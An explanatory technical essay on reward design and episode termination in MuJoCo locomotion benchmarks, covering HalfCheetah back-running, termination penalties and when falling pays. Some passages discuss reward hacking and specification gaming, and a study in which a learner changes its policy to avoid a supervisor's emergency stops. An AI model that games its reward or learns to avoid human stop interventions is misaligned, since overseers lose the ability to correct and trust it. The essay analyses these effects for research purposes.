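The cheetah's reward at each step is its forward velocity minus 0.1 times the sum of its six squared motor commands, according to the Farama Foundation. The policy's input includes the torso's height and angle, which show whether the cheetah is upside down, but the reward uses neither.

Suppose a cheetah moves 0.1 m forward in one step, a speed of 2 metres per second, and its squared motor commands add up to 2. Its reward is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, whether it is on its feet or on its back. At that rate, it earns 1,800 over a full episode.

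Posture makes no difference over a whole episode either. Each step's velocity is the change in position divided by 0.05 seconds, so adding up the forward rewards cancels all the positions in between:

sum of forward rewards = 20 × (final position − starting position)

Each metre of progress is therefore worth 20, however the cheetah covers it.

Suppose a cheetah running upright at 5 metres per second flips onto its back at step 500. Ignoring motor costs, it would have earned 5,000 by staying upright. If it continues on its back at 2 metres per second, it earns 3,500. If it lies still with its motors off, it earns 2,500, the same as if the flip had ended the episode, because HalfCheetah has no alive bonus. The lack of a termination rule therefore helps a fallen cheetah only if it can still move forward or get up again.

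When a fast cheetah falls, the lost speed alone can be a large penalty. In *GEP-PG*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) used the same reward and ended episodes only at 1,000 steps. They found that a cheetah running too fast might fall, which caused a sudden drop in performance close to the optimum. They call this a "gradient cliff", where a slightly more aggressive policy scores far worse. HalfCheetah therefore has an incentive to stay on its feet, but only once it can run well on them, because early in training it has almost no speed to lose.

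### Documented cases

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), a widely read essay by robotics researcher Alex Irpan on the failures of reinforcement learning, includes a video of a cheetah running on its back. Irpan calls the policy, which came from the Normalized Advantage Function algorithm, "really, really dumb". The video is a single example, without a score.

A more systematic comparison comes from Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017), in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration*. They trained HalfCheetah with DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), an algorithm that needs some added randomness to try out new behaviour. They compared four ways of exploring:

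- no added noise
- independent random noise on every motor command
- noise on the motor commands that drifts smoothly from step to step
- noise on the weights of the policy network itself

Training lasted a million steps, or 1,000 full episodes. The first three methods all quickly settled on a policy that flipped the cheetah onto its back and "wiggled" it forward. With noise on the network's weights, training began similarly but then moved away from this behaviour and reached significantly higher returns.

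It is unclear how common back-running is. Irpan shows one run, and Plappert and colleagues describe what each method tended to do without counting runs. A low score isn't enough to identify it. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) logs a search for better HalfCheetah training settings, in which the return rose from 3,512 to 7,622, while many failed settings ended at around 1,700 to 1,900. If the episodes had the standard length, the best policy averaged at least 7.6 metres per second and the failed ones roughly 2. The log doesn't describe the gaits, and a cheetah could score 1,800 by wiggling on its back or by trotting slowly on its feet. Finding out which would require watching the video or checking the torso angle.

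### How a policy gets stuck on its back

Irpan offers a guess at how his cheetah ended up there:

1. While acting at random, the policy found that falling forward was better than standing still.
2. It repeated this until it fell forward consistently.
3. It then found that one burst of force produced a backflip, which earned slightly more.
4. The backflip became a habit too.
5. From then on, the cheetah was always on its back, where learning to wiggle forward was probably easier than learning to get up and run.

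The reward makes the first steps toward running on its back plausible for HalfCheetah. A random policy's return consists mostly of the penalty for motor effort. In the benchmark of Duan and colleagues, which had half the current control cost and episodes of at most 500 steps, a random policy averaged about −91 on HalfCheetah. A fall that carries the cheetah half a metre forward adds 10, and the reward has no penalty for falling. A backflip that carries it another half metre adds another 10.

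Why doesn't the policy then learn to get up? Take a cheetah that moves at 2 metres per second on its back, and ignore motor costs. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Plappert and colleagues used, its value is 2 / (1 − 0.99) = 200. Suppose getting up takes 40 steps, or 2 seconds, during which it makes no progress. Its value at the start of the attempt is then

0.99⁴⁰ × (upright speed × 100) ≈ 67 × upright speed

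If the cheetah can run at 5 metres per second once it is up, this comes to about 335, so getting up is worthwhile. If it can run at only 1 metre per second, this comes to 67, and it does better to stay on its back. The break-even speed is about 3 metres per second.

A policy that has spent most of its training upside down has had little practice running upright, so it is probably too slow at it to gain anything by getting up. A failed attempt to get up is even worse, because the cheetah loses forward progress and is still on its back. Back-running is therefore a local optimum, meaning that it is better than any small variation on it but is not the best solution overall.

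The policy could also learn not to flip over in the first place, an option Irpan doesn't discuss. Every episode starts with the cheetah upright, so the policy wouldn't have to learn to get up. But it would face a similar problem, because a cheetah that stays on its feet without knowing how to run earns less than one that flips over and wiggles.

This may be why adding noise to the network's weights helped. Plappert and colleagues drew this noise once per episode and kept it fixed, so the altered policy always responded to the same state in the same way during that episode. Noise on the motor commands only makes the usual flip a little shakier, and the cheetah probably still lands on its back. With altered weights, the cheetah might not flip at all, which would give the learner a whole episode of upright movement to learn from. Plappert and colleagues scaled the weight noise to change the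 motor commands by a comparable amount, so stronger noise alone does not explain the difference.

The results of Colas and colleagues also point to exploration, though less directly. They first ran a search that ignored the reward and tried to produce as many different behaviours as possible, then trained DDPG on the recorded experience. Across 20 runs per method, this scored higher than ordinary DDPG on HalfCheetah, and the results varied less. Colas and colleagues do not say whether the ordinary runs ended in back-running, so the improvement may have had other causes. In the tuning log, a setting with more early exploration and a wider spread of actions also raised the return from 6,242 to 7,622, although the return was already well above those of the failed settings.

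### Can an overturned cheetah get up?

The calculation above assumed that a cheetah can get up in 2 seconds, but it is not certain that it can get up at all.

Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, trained HalfCheetah without any reward for running, instead rewarding the policy for being able to reach many different final states. In episodes of 100 steps, or 5 seconds, it learned forward flips, backflips and triple backflips. This body evidently flips readily, with or without a reward for speed. During a triple backflip, the cheetah passes from upside down to upright more than once, but it has momentum from the take-off that a cheetah lying still on its back lacks. Kwon marks the outcome of some flips as unknown, so not all of them can be counted as landings on the feet.

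*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, treats an overturned cheetah as stuck for good. The paper studies robots that learn without regular resets and have to request help when they can't continue. Its cheetah has to match a target speed of 3 to 8 metres per second, which changes every 500 steps, and its motor commands are multiplied by five. Any state in which the torso has turned more than 120 degrees counts as irreversible. The algorithm learned to recognise such states and needed about 750 resets to reach its final performance.

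This is weak evidence that the cheetah can't get up, because the label depends only on the angle, and Xie and colleagues did not test whether a trained policy could right it. Their algorithm also assumes that every state after an irreversible one is irreversible, which conflicts with Kwon's flips, where the cheetah passes 120 degrees and then lands on its feet. The label may be right for a cheetah at rest on its back but wrong for one in mid-air.

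Their method also removes any reason to run upside down. It gives every irreversible state a fixed value of

(lowest possible reward − ε) / (1 − γ)

where ε is an optional extra penalty. For the cheetah, ε is 0 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the value is 0. That is also the value a learner assigns after a termination. In effect, Xie and colleagues gave HalfCheetah the tilt limit it lacks, and set it at 120 degrees.

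### Swimmer cannot fall

Neither HalfCheetah nor Swimmer ends an episode early, but for different reasons. HalfCheetah can fall onto its back, and its designers chose to let the episode continue when it does. Swimmer moves in a horizontal plane, so it cannot fall or land upside down.

Duan and colleagues call Swimmer the simplest of their locomotion tasks because it has no states from which it can't recover, whereas the other robots may fall down or flip over. A learner can therefore explore in Swimmer without much risk of getting stuck. Their results fit this explanation. The table gives the average return over all of training, with the standard deviation, from five runs of each of four algorithms.

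| Algorithm | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 92.3 ± 0.1 | 1,183 ± 69 |
| TNPG | 96.0 ± 0.2 | 1,730 ± 185 |
| TRPO | 96.0 ± 0.2 | 1,914 ± 120 |
| DDPG | 85.8 ± 1.8 | 2,149 ± 703 |

On Swimmer, the standard deviation is at most about 2% of the average. On HalfCheetah, it ranges from 6% to 33% and is largest for DDPG, which Plappert and colleagues later found making HalfCheetah run on its back. Some of the DDPG runs may have got stuck in that gait, but Duan and colleagues also found DDPG less stable in general. Swimmer has only two motors to HalfCheetah's six, which probably also makes its results more consistent.

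Swimmer cannot fall, but training on it can still get stuck in a local optimum. In the same benchmark, the REPS algorithm averaged only 3.8 on Swimmer, while the two best algorithms averaged 96. Duan and colleagues describe REPS as especially prone to settling early on a poor solution. *Proximal Policy Optimization via Enhanced Exploration Efficiency* (2020) found that PPO reached the best result on Swimmer only when the initial exploration noise was between 0.2 and 0.3, and got stuck in a local optimum with other settings. Neither study describes how the stuck swimmers moved.

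The closest thing to back-running in Swimmer would be swimming tail first. As with Humanoid, the reward ignores heading, so swimming tail first would earn the same reward as swimming head first at the same forward speed and effort. It would hardly look like a mistake, since the body is just a chain of three links.

### Is back-running gaming the reward?

One could call running on its back a case of specification gaming. The Farama Foundation describes the goal as making the cheetah *run* forward as fast as possible, and traces the design to the paper "A Cat-Like Robot Real-Time Learning to Run". The designers presumably wanted the cheetah to run on its feet, as cats do, but they rewarded any forward movement, and the policy earned that reward in a way they would have rejected.

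The opposite view is that the policy did the task as specified. The reward is for speed with little motor effort, and it leaves the method open. Much of the appeal of reinforcement learning is that the designer doesn't need to know in advance which gait suits a body best. On this view, the cheetah breaks no rule by running on its back, and if posture matters, the designer should add a rule about it.

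Irpan gives a third answer, which fits the evidence best. He uses "reward hacking" for a clever solution that earns more reward than the one the designer had in mind, as in a boat-racing game where collecting power-ups earned more points than finishing the race. By this definition, back-running isn't a hack, because running properly earns more reward. Irpan considers reward hacking the exception and attributes the cheetah's back-running to a more common problem, in which a learner explores too little and settles on a poor solution.

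The two problems call for different fixes. The designer of the boat game has to change the reward, because a better learner would exploit the game more thoroughly. In HalfCheetah, a better learner should abandon back-running if upright running is faster, which is roughly what happened when Plappert and colleagues changed only how their algorithm explored.

The reward is still partly responsible. A cheetah wiggling on its back earns reward steadily, so a policy can get stuck there. Ending the episode when the cheetah flips over would cut off that reward, and a large enough penalty for being upside down would cancel it. Either change might have kept even the agents that explored less effectively on their feet.

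Irpan's answer also depends on upright running being the faster gait. That was true of the policies Plappert and colleagues trained, but nobody has shown that it is true of the best possible policies. If HalfCheetah could run faster on its back than on its feet, running on its back would be a hack by Irpan's definition, and better exploration would only make a learner more likely to find it.

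## How ending an episode acts as a penalty

When a Hopper falls over, its episode terminates, so it cannot keep earning reward as a HalfCheetah can by wiggling forward on its back after flipping over. A fall is therefore a large loss for the learner, even though Hopper's reward code subtracts no points for it. The size of this loss can be calculated from the learning target.

### What a fall costs with and without termination

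The target from the first section, in symbols, is

target = r + γ (1 − d) V(s′)

where r is the reward for the step, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state, and d is 1 if the step ended in a termination and 0 otherwise. When d is 1, the second term disappears. Termination therefore takes away γV(s′), the discounted value of whatever the robot could still have earned after the fall. This is the implicit penalty.

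Suppose a robot earns 3 per step while upright and could earn 0.5 per step by crawling after a fall. With γ = 0.99, being upright has a value of 3 / 0.01 = 300 and being on the ground has a value of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. A fall therefore loses 250 if the episode continues and the full 300 if it ends.

So termination accounts for only 50 of the 300. The robot would lose the other 250 anyway, because crawling is slower than walking. Similarly, when the Hopper in the first section fell and its target dropped by 298, termination caused only the part of that drop that the Hopper could have earned back on the ground.

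The result changes if the robot does something else after it falls:

| Behaviour after the fall | Reward per step | Value after the fall | Loss without termination | Loss with termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawls forward | 0.5 | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Lies still with motors off | 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Thrashes without moving | −0.5 | −50 | 350 | 300 |

Termination penalises falling only if the learner would expect a positive return from continuing after the fall. If that expected return is zero, termination has no effect on the return. If it is negative, termination raises the return from falling, and with enough negative reward a learner can even gain by falling, as the next section explains.

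The penalty depends on the value the learner expects from its current policy. A fallen robot can always avoid the control cost by switching its motors off, so a well-trained policy should rarely do much worse than zero on the ground. An untrained policy may thrash and incur that cost.

### The discount factor and the stage of training

All the values above are proportional to 1 / (1 − γ). The loss from a fall with termination is 30 at γ = 0.9, 300 at γ = 0.99 and 3,000 at γ = 0.999. Termination accounts for one-sixth of the loss in each case.

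A larger γ also makes the learner more patient, which matters when a risky gait pays well for a while. Suppose the robot can switch to a faster gait that earns 4 per step but always ends in a fall after N steps, with no way to back out. With termination, this gait is worth

4 × (1 − γᴺ) / (1 − γ)

and the safe gait is worth 3 / (1 − γ). The faster gait is better if γᴺ is below 1/4. That takes 14 steps at γ = 0.9, 138 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,386 steps at γ = 0.999.

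In Hopper, 138 steps last 1.1 seconds. At the usual γ of 0.99, running one metre per second faster and crashing after 1.5 seconds would therefore earn a higher discounted return than hopping safely forever. Without discounting, the crash would score about 750 and the safe gait about 3,000 over a full episode.

Raising γ would fix this example but can make learning worse. In *RVI-SAC*, Hisaki and Ono (2024) trained SAC (soft actor-critic), a widely used algorithm, on all six tasks with several discount factors. Swimmer needed a γ of 0.999, but on the other five tasks 0.99 worked best and 0.999 lowered performance.

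The loss from a fall also grows as the policy improves, because a better policy would have earned more reward in the rest of the episode. Suppose a policy early in training earns about 1 per step and falls after 20 steps whatever it does. With termination, its value at the start of the episode is about 18, so it loses 18 if it falls immediately, compared with 300 for a trained policy.

In relative terms, though, termination increases the loss from a fall more for the beginner than for the trained policy. Suppose the beginner can already crawl after a fall, which is worth 50. Without termination, its value at the start is about 59, with 18 from the first 20 steps and 41 from crawling afterwards. An immediate fall lowers that to 50, a loss of 9. Termination doubles this loss to 18, but raises the trained policy's loss by only a fifth, from 250 to 300.

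### Termination as a constraint

One can also read the healthy bounds as a constraint: go as fast as possible, but never leave the bounds. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, worked out when ending the episode gives the same answer as enforcing the constraint. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task with states, actions and rewards.)

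The starting point is a constrained problem in which every step has a cost as well as a reward. The goal is to maximize total reward over a fixed number of steps while keeping total cost within a budget. For the health check, an unhealthy state would have a cost of 1 and the budget would be 0.

The early-terminated problem replaces the constraint with a terminal reward, rₑ, which the learner receives when the total cost exceeds the budget and the robot enters an absorbing state. According to Proposition 1 in the paper, this problem has the same optimal policy as the constrained problem if rₑ is "sufficient small", meaning far enough below zero.

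The proof is short. A policy that respects the constraint collects the same total in both problems. A policy that breaks it collects its rewards up to that point, plus rₑ. The two problems therefore agree if

rₑ < best total within the constraint − best total before a violation

Suppose the safe gait earns 3 per step for 1,000 steps, a total of 3,000, and a faster gait earns 4 per step but falls at step 900, after collecting 3,600. The safe gait then has the higher return only if the terminal reward for falling is below −600. If the faster gait falls at step 700, it collects only 2,800, so the safe gait has the higher return even with a terminal reward of zero.

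The standard MuJoCo tasks have no terminal reward, so their rₑ is zero. Whether zero is low enough depends on the kind of constraint. Sun and colleagues call a constraint *loose* if the best policy for the unconstrained problem already satisfies it, and *tight* if it doesn't. Avoiding a pool of lava that lies across the shortest route to a goal is a tight constraint, because the best unconstrained policy would go through it.

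For a loose constraint, a terminal reward of zero is enough as long as no policy would collect a negative total reward after violating it. Ending the episode at a fall then can't increase a policy's total reward, so a policy that falls still can't beat the best policy, which never falls. As with the sign rule, termination doesn't change the optimal policy and can only affect how quickly a learner finds it.

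Sun and colleagues assume, without testing it, that the termination bounds in Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid are loose. That would be plausible if the bounds only ruled out falling, but they are stricter. Hopper's torso, for example, has to stay within 11.5 degrees of vertical. If the fastest possible hop leans by 15 degrees, the bound excludes it even though the Hopper never falls.

The case for ending episodes early is that the learner wastes no time on states it should never visit. For deterministic problems with a finite number of states, Sun and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the reward lost during learning compared with the best policy. In the worst case, regret without termination is larger by a factor of at least

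(all states) / (all states − forbidden states + 1)

If 900 of 1,000 states are forbidden, the factor is about 10. The theorem doesn't cover robots with continuous states, but the intuition also applies to them, because in most of its possible positions a Hopper is lying on the floor in some way.

A learner whose episodes keep ending early visits only a small region around the starting pose, a drawback that Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. To address it, they gave the policy a learned summary of the last few steps, which helped it generalise to states it had not yet visited. Despite the drawback, their locomotion learners did far better with termination than without it.

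### How large a terminal penalty has to be

Proposition 1 doesn't establish how negative the terminal reward must be, but Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give a formula for this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They call a state irrecoverable if it isn't yet a violation but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. A Hopper that has tipped too far to catch itself is in such a state for a few steps before the health check fails.

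Assume that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within H steps. After a violation, the learner pays a cost C on every step forever, which amounts to a one-off penalty of C / (1 − γ). The optimal policy then avoids all irrecoverable states if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. The factor γᴴ is there because the penalty arrives late. The longer a doomed robot can keep collecting reward before it hits the ground, the larger the penalty has to be.

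Ordinary termination corresponds to C = 0. If rewards lie between 3 and 4, this is enough when γᴴ is above 1/4, the same break-even point as for the faster gait above. But if a safe robot might earn as little as 0 per step, C = 0 never satisfies the formula. With r_max = 4, H = 10 and γ = 0.99, C must then exceed 0.42, which is equivalent to a one-off penalty of about 42. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller penalty may work.

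In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues removed the alive bonus from Hopper, Ant and Humanoid because it already encodes the safety goal in the reward. They also added a rule to HalfCheetah that ends the episode when the head touches the ground.

In theory, a designer could simply choose an enormous penalty. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, under mild assumptions, some finite penalty is always large enough and any larger one also works. The minimum depends on the rewards, the discount factor and the robot's dynamics, and designers often can't calculate it.

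A huge penalty can discourage exploration and make the numerical problem harder to solve. *ROSARL* (2023) notes that learners may still enter unsafe states if the penalty is too small, but take longer to train if it is too large. It proposes an algorithm that learns the penalty along with the task. Sun and colleagues saw a mild version of this trade-off in navigation tasks, where lower terminal rewards made policies more cautious, with fewer violations but slightly lower returns.

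### When the penalty lands on a healthy step

Code that treats a time limit as a termination, the error described in the first section, applies the same penalty to a robot that is still in a healthy state. If a robot earns 3 per step, its observations don't include the time, and γ = 0.99, its correct value estimate V is 300. In episodes of 1,000 steps, the error gives one step in 1,000 a target of 3, while the rest have the correct target of 3 + 0.99V, so V settles at about 273. With 300-step episodes, it settles at about 226. With 1,000-step episodes and γ = 0.999, it settles at about 1,500, half the correct value of 3,000.

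This fits the results of Pardo and colleagues, who found that the uncorrected learner often performed drastically worse without discounting. Learners with the correction also clearly outperformed those without it on long test runs of Hopper and Walker2d.

The error should matter most in tasks where episodes usually reach the time limit. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of how environment design affects training, found that correcting it significantly improved results, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah episodes end only at the time limit, and Ant episodes almost never terminate earlier under the default bounds.

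When an algorithm stores old steps and learns from them repeatedly, the stored false terminations also go out of date, because how often the time limit cuts off a given state depends on the policy at the time. In a simple grid world, Pardo and colleagues found that an uncorrected learner did much worse with a larger memory, while memory size made almost no difference to a corrected one.

### Termination with no reward attached

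In the walking tasks, the effects of termination and reward are hard to separate, because a fall also ends forward progress. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) report a cleaner test in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. They used Lunar Lander, a small non-MuJoCo simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad.

One method fine-tunes a policy that already has some skill, using feedback from a supervisor who can only press an emergency stop. The supervisor was a trained policy. Normally, the learner receives an extra reward of −1 for each stop, and a separate term in the objective keeps its policy close to the original.

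The extra reward was set to zero in the test, so the supervisor's stops carried no explicit penalty. The learner still treated each stop as a termination, and the policy, which should have stayed as it was, changed to avoid stops. As a result, its success rate at landing collapsed. According to the paper, a stopped episode yields no further reward of any kind, and this loss outweighed the pull toward the original policy.

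The learner avoided the stops, so by the sign rule it must have estimated a positive value for continuing. The test shows that termination alone can change a policy for the worse. It covers only one simple task and one algorithm, so it can't show how strong the effect is in Hopper or Humanoid.

Pronovost and colleagues fixed the problem by treating a stop as a truncation. The target becomes −e + γV(s′), where e is 1 if the supervisor pressed the stop and 0 otherwise. The episode still ends, but the only penalty for the stop is the 1 they chose to subtract.

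### Alternatives to a hard ending

Other methods also soften the implicit penalty or replace it with one the designer controls. The table gives the target for a step on which the robot breaks a bound.

| Method | Target |
|---|---|
| No ending rule | r + γV(s′) |
| Termination | r |
| Termination with a fixed penalty p | r − p |
| Value-bootstrapped termination | r + γV(s′) − σ |
| Random termination with probability δ | (1 − δ) × (r + γV(s′)) |
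| Reset cost c with average reward ρ | r − c − ρ + V(starting state) |

A **fixed penalty** is the simplest option, but the right size changes during training as the values of states shift. In *AGILE*, a software workflow for training humanoid robots, Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026) point out that the terminal reward has to be lower than the value of every state in which the episode might end. If a struggling policy's expected return from continuing is −50, a penalty of 20 makes falling the better choice.

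**Value-bootstrapped termination.** Zhao and colleagues add the estimated value of the final state to the target, so that ending the episode is neutral, and then subtract a constant σ for a bad ending such as a fall. They first rescale the rewards to a standard size so that they can use the same σ of 5 for every task.

A penalty of 5 can build up, though it sounds small next to values in the hundreds. The learner gets no data from after a fall, so it estimates the value of a fallen state from similar states just before it. If the fallen state and the state before it have the same estimate V and the reward is zero, then V = 0.99V − 5, which gives V = −500. Zhao and colleagues cite the same figure as the effective size of the penalty. This feedback is also risky because a poor estimate goes straight back into the targets. They advise lowering σ if the errors in the value estimates start to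 grow.

When the method was tested on a Booster T1 humanoid robot that had to stand up from the ground, more episodes reached the time limit than with a hand-tuned penalty, and the results varied much less across the five random seeds. This supports the claim that the method needs less tuning, but the comparison covers only one task, and reaching the time limit shows only that the robot avoided a bad ending, not that it stood up well.

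*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) gives each violation a termination probability δ, which increases with the size of the violation up to a maximum that the designer sets for each constraint. The simulation continues, so the robot can recover, but the learner multiplies the current and all future rewards by 1 − δ.

For the robot that earns 3 per step, a single violation with δ = 0.25 lowers the value from 300 to 225. A lean that gives δ = 0.05 on every step lowers it to about 48. This strongly discourages leaning, but the penalty is still smaller for a small lean than for a large one, which isn't the case with a hard bound. The method needs non-negative rewards, since shrinking negative future rewards would reward the violation. Chane-Sane and colleagues note that this is no real restriction if rewards have a lower limit, because the designer can add a constant.

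Constraints as Terminations (CaT) trained a four-legged robot, Solo-12, with more than 60 constraints, including ones on torques, contacts and posture. On flat ground in simulation, CaT reached an average return of 682.9 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A competing method for constrained learning reached 593.2 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. Two versions with hard termination for every constraint scored zero, probably because an untrained robot always breaks at least one constraint, so termination removes all the future reward it could learn from.

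This is weak evidence against the MuJoCo bounds. Those tasks have at most a few bounds, and every episode starts well inside them. Chane-Sane and colleagues also kept some hard constraints, including one that forbids the robot's body or knees from hitting anything.

Chane-Sane and colleagues normally applied their style constraints, which included keeping the body nearly level, only on flat ground. When they enforced these constraints everywhere, the real robot's average success rate on an obstacle course fell from 79% to 34%. On a platform about as high as the robot, it fell from 78% to 18%, since climbing up requires tilting the body. In Sun and colleagues' terms, the style constraints were probably loose on flat ground and tight on the obstacles.

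Ordinary termination doesn't work for algorithms that maximise the average reward per step over an unlimited time instead of a discounted return. If a fallen robot earns zero forever, its long-run average is zero, so a policy that falls after an hour scores the same as one that falls at once.

The usual solution is to return the robot to its starting pose after a fall, continue as if the episode had not ended, and subtract a reset penalty from the reward. Without the reset penalty, a fall no longer carries the implicit penalty of ending the episode. A gait that earns 4 per step and falls every 100 steps then averages 4 and beats a safe gait that earns 3, ignoring the time needed to get back up to speed. A reset penalty of 100 lowers its average to 3, which ties the two gaits. If the same gait fell every 200 steps, a tie would require a penalty of 200. The right penalty therefore depends on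 how the robot moves, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

The earlier method ATRPO used a fixed reset penalty of 100 for the MuJoCo tasks. Hisaki and Ono instead let the designer set a maximum frequency of resets, and the algorithm raises the penalty when the robot falls too often and lowers it when falls are rare. To test whether this adjustment was worthwhile, they also trained Ant with fixed penalties of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500, and only the penalty of 10 did well.

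If the experiments used the default bounds, Ant's resets came almost entirely from jumping above 1.0 m or from numerical errors, because an overturned Ant still counts as healthy. The best penalty for Ant would then mostly penalize jumping too high, so it would be a poor guide to the right penalty for a fall in Hopper or Humanoid.

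## When falling pays

If a learner's expected reward from continuing is negative, it does better by falling, because reward after termination counts as zero. A more capable learner then falls sooner. But learners also end episodes early when staying up would bring more reward. Typically, the robot dives forward to collect reward for a short burst of progress because it can't yet stay on its feet long enough to collect more. Both problems make the robot fall early, but they have different causes and respond differently to changes in the reward.

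### A quick fall against 1,000 steps at −0.3

Suppose a robot can stay up for a full episode, but it earns −0.3 per step because its penalty for motor use exceeds its alive bonus. It can also throw itself to the ground in 10 steps, earning −1 per step. The table compares the two choices with these rewards and with 0.5 added to each step's reward.

| Rewards | Stay up for 1,000 steps | Fall in 10 steps |
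|---|---|---|
| Original, undiscounted | −300 | −10 |
| Original, γ = 0.99 | −30 | −9.6 |
| With 0.5 added, undiscounted | +200 | −5 |
| With 0.5 added, γ = 0.99 | +20 | −4.8 |

Falling earns more with the original rewards, but staying up earns more once the constant is added, because the robot that stays up collects the extra 0.5 a thousand times and the one that falls collects it only ten times. If both episodes ran for 1,000 steps, as they do in HalfCheetah, the constant would add 500 to each and wouldn't change which earns more, so HalfCheetah doesn't need an alive bonus.

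Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never reverses the choice between falling and staying up. Duan and colleagues multiplied all rewards by 0.1 when they trained DDPG, so this could not have made falling more attractive. Subtracting the average reward, however, could turn a task that rewards survival into one that punishes it. AGILE's reward normalisation avoids this problem because it divides by a running standard deviation without subtracting anything.

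Whether falling is better also depends on the discount factor. With the original rewards and γ = 0.9, staying up is worth −3 and falling is worth −6.5, so the robot should stay up. The losses from falling are concentrated in the first 10 steps, and a low γ gives little weight to the hundreds of small later losses that falling avoids. Falling becomes better only when γ is above about 0.965.

*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows the same effect on an inverted pendulum, a pole that must be balanced upright. When the task was to minimise costs, adding termination created a false optimum in which the pendulum went out of bounds and so avoided further costs. With an alive bonus, or with positive rewards in place of costs, termination removed local optima instead. According to the paper, earlier work had not sufficiently stressed the danger of combining termination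 with negative rewards.

### The general result

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this reversal in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that no computer could run exactly, and a variant that already knows how its environment works. They defined death as the point when an agent stops receiving observations and rewards. They showed that, for an agent that maximises value, this is equivalent to entering the zero-reward absorbing state that describes termination in the walking tasks.

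Two theorems about the variant that knows its environment follow from this:

- If rewards are bounded and never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death.
- If rewards are bounded and always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

The proofs compare each option's value with zero, the value of death. In the first theorem, Martin and colleagues assume that at least one action has a nonzero value. Since no reward is negative, that value must be positive, so the action is better than death. In the second theorem, every action that keeps the agent alive has a negative value, so death is better than any of them.

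The reward after death stays at zero, so shifting all other rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 changes death from the worst outcome to the best. If a designer made death an explicit state in the environment and lowered its reward by the same amount, the shift would not change the agent's behaviour.

Neither theorem covers tasks with both positive and negative rewards, such as the walking tasks. Hopper comes close to the first case, since a healthy Hopper gets a negative reward only when it moves backward at about 1 metre per second or faster. Ant can get a reward as low as about −3 on a healthy step, even when it isn't moving.

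Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI becomes more confident that its environment is safe each time it survives a risk, since it can never observe its own death. Learners in the walking tasks can observe termination, and may do so thousands of times, because a new episode follows each one.

### Do the default rewards pay for falling?

At the start of training, a policy's motor commands are close to random. A simple test is therefore to calculate the average reward for a robot that applies random torques but makes no net progress. If each command is uniformly distributed between −L and L, its average square is L²/3, so

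expected control cost = control weight × number of motors × L² / 3

The table uses the v5 defaults from the Farama Foundation and leaves out contact costs.

| Body | Motors | Limit L | Control weight | Expected control cost | Alive bonus | Net reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 | +0.999 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1 | +0.998 |
| Humanoid | 17 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 5 | +4.91 |
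| Ant | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1 | −0.33 |

For Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, the bonus is at least 50 times the expected control cost, so even a robot that moves at random gains from staying healthy. Contact costs could matter only for Humanoid. They are negligible under the formula in its documentation, but the documentation's list of settings allows them to reach 10 per step, twice the bonus. Even if the list is right, cancelling the bonus would take a force of about 3,200 newtons, the weight of a 320 kg mass, far more than a Humanoid standing still should exert on the floor.

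Ant is the exception, and its contact cost lowers the net reward slightly further, to −0.37 at worst. Normally distributed random commands have a higher control cost than uniform ones. With a standard deviation of 1 and clipping at the motor limits, the control cost is about 2.1 per step and the net reward about −1.1.

With random torques on Ant, the bonus minus the control cost seems to have gone from positive to negative since 2016. The Ant in Duan et al. (2016) had a control weight of 0.005 and a bonus of 0.05. If its commands had the same range as today's, the control cost of random torques was about 0.013 per step, well below the bonus. Consistent with this, the paper's random policy averaged a positive return of 13.4 on Ant. The control weight is now 100 times as large, but the bonus is only 20 times as large.

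So does Ant learn to end its episodes, which in practice means leaping above 1.0 m? There seem to be no published reports of this, and the numbers suggest why. With γ = 0.99, its main options early in training are worth roughly the following:

- Keep applying random torques: −33
- Leap out of bounds, if five steps at full power are enough: −16
- Switch the motors off: +96 to +100

Leaping earns more reward than flailing, but lying still earns far more than either and is much easier to learn. Any reduction in motor effort raises the reward immediately, and the net reward turns positive when the typical (root-mean-square) command falls below about 0.5, compared with 0.58 for uniform random commands. Attempting a leap incurs a larger effort penalty on every step until it succeeds.

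Falling is therefore the better choice only if the *best* behaviour the learner can find while staying up has a negative value. A negative average reward at the start of training is a warning sign, but it doesn't by itself make falling better.

The risk is greater when someone loads a different robot into one of these environments. The Farama Foundation recommends starting with a control weight of zero and raising it as needed, and its example with the ANYmal B robot uses 0.001 instead of Ant's 0.5. This is sensible because real robots may use much larger motor commands. At the default weight, a single motor with commands between −40 and 40 would incur an average penalty of 267 per step. Unlike Ant, ANYmal B can easily end an episode by letting its body sink below 0.48 m. With a penalty this large, a policy that still needs appreciable motor effort to stand would get more reward by sitting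 down immediately to end the episode.

### Training with many penalties

Controllers for real robots need smooth, gentle movements, so designers often add penalties for large or rapidly changing commands. AGILE's walking tasks have 15 to 22 reward terms. Early in training, the robot incurs many of these penalties before it learns to earn the rewards that should outweigh them.

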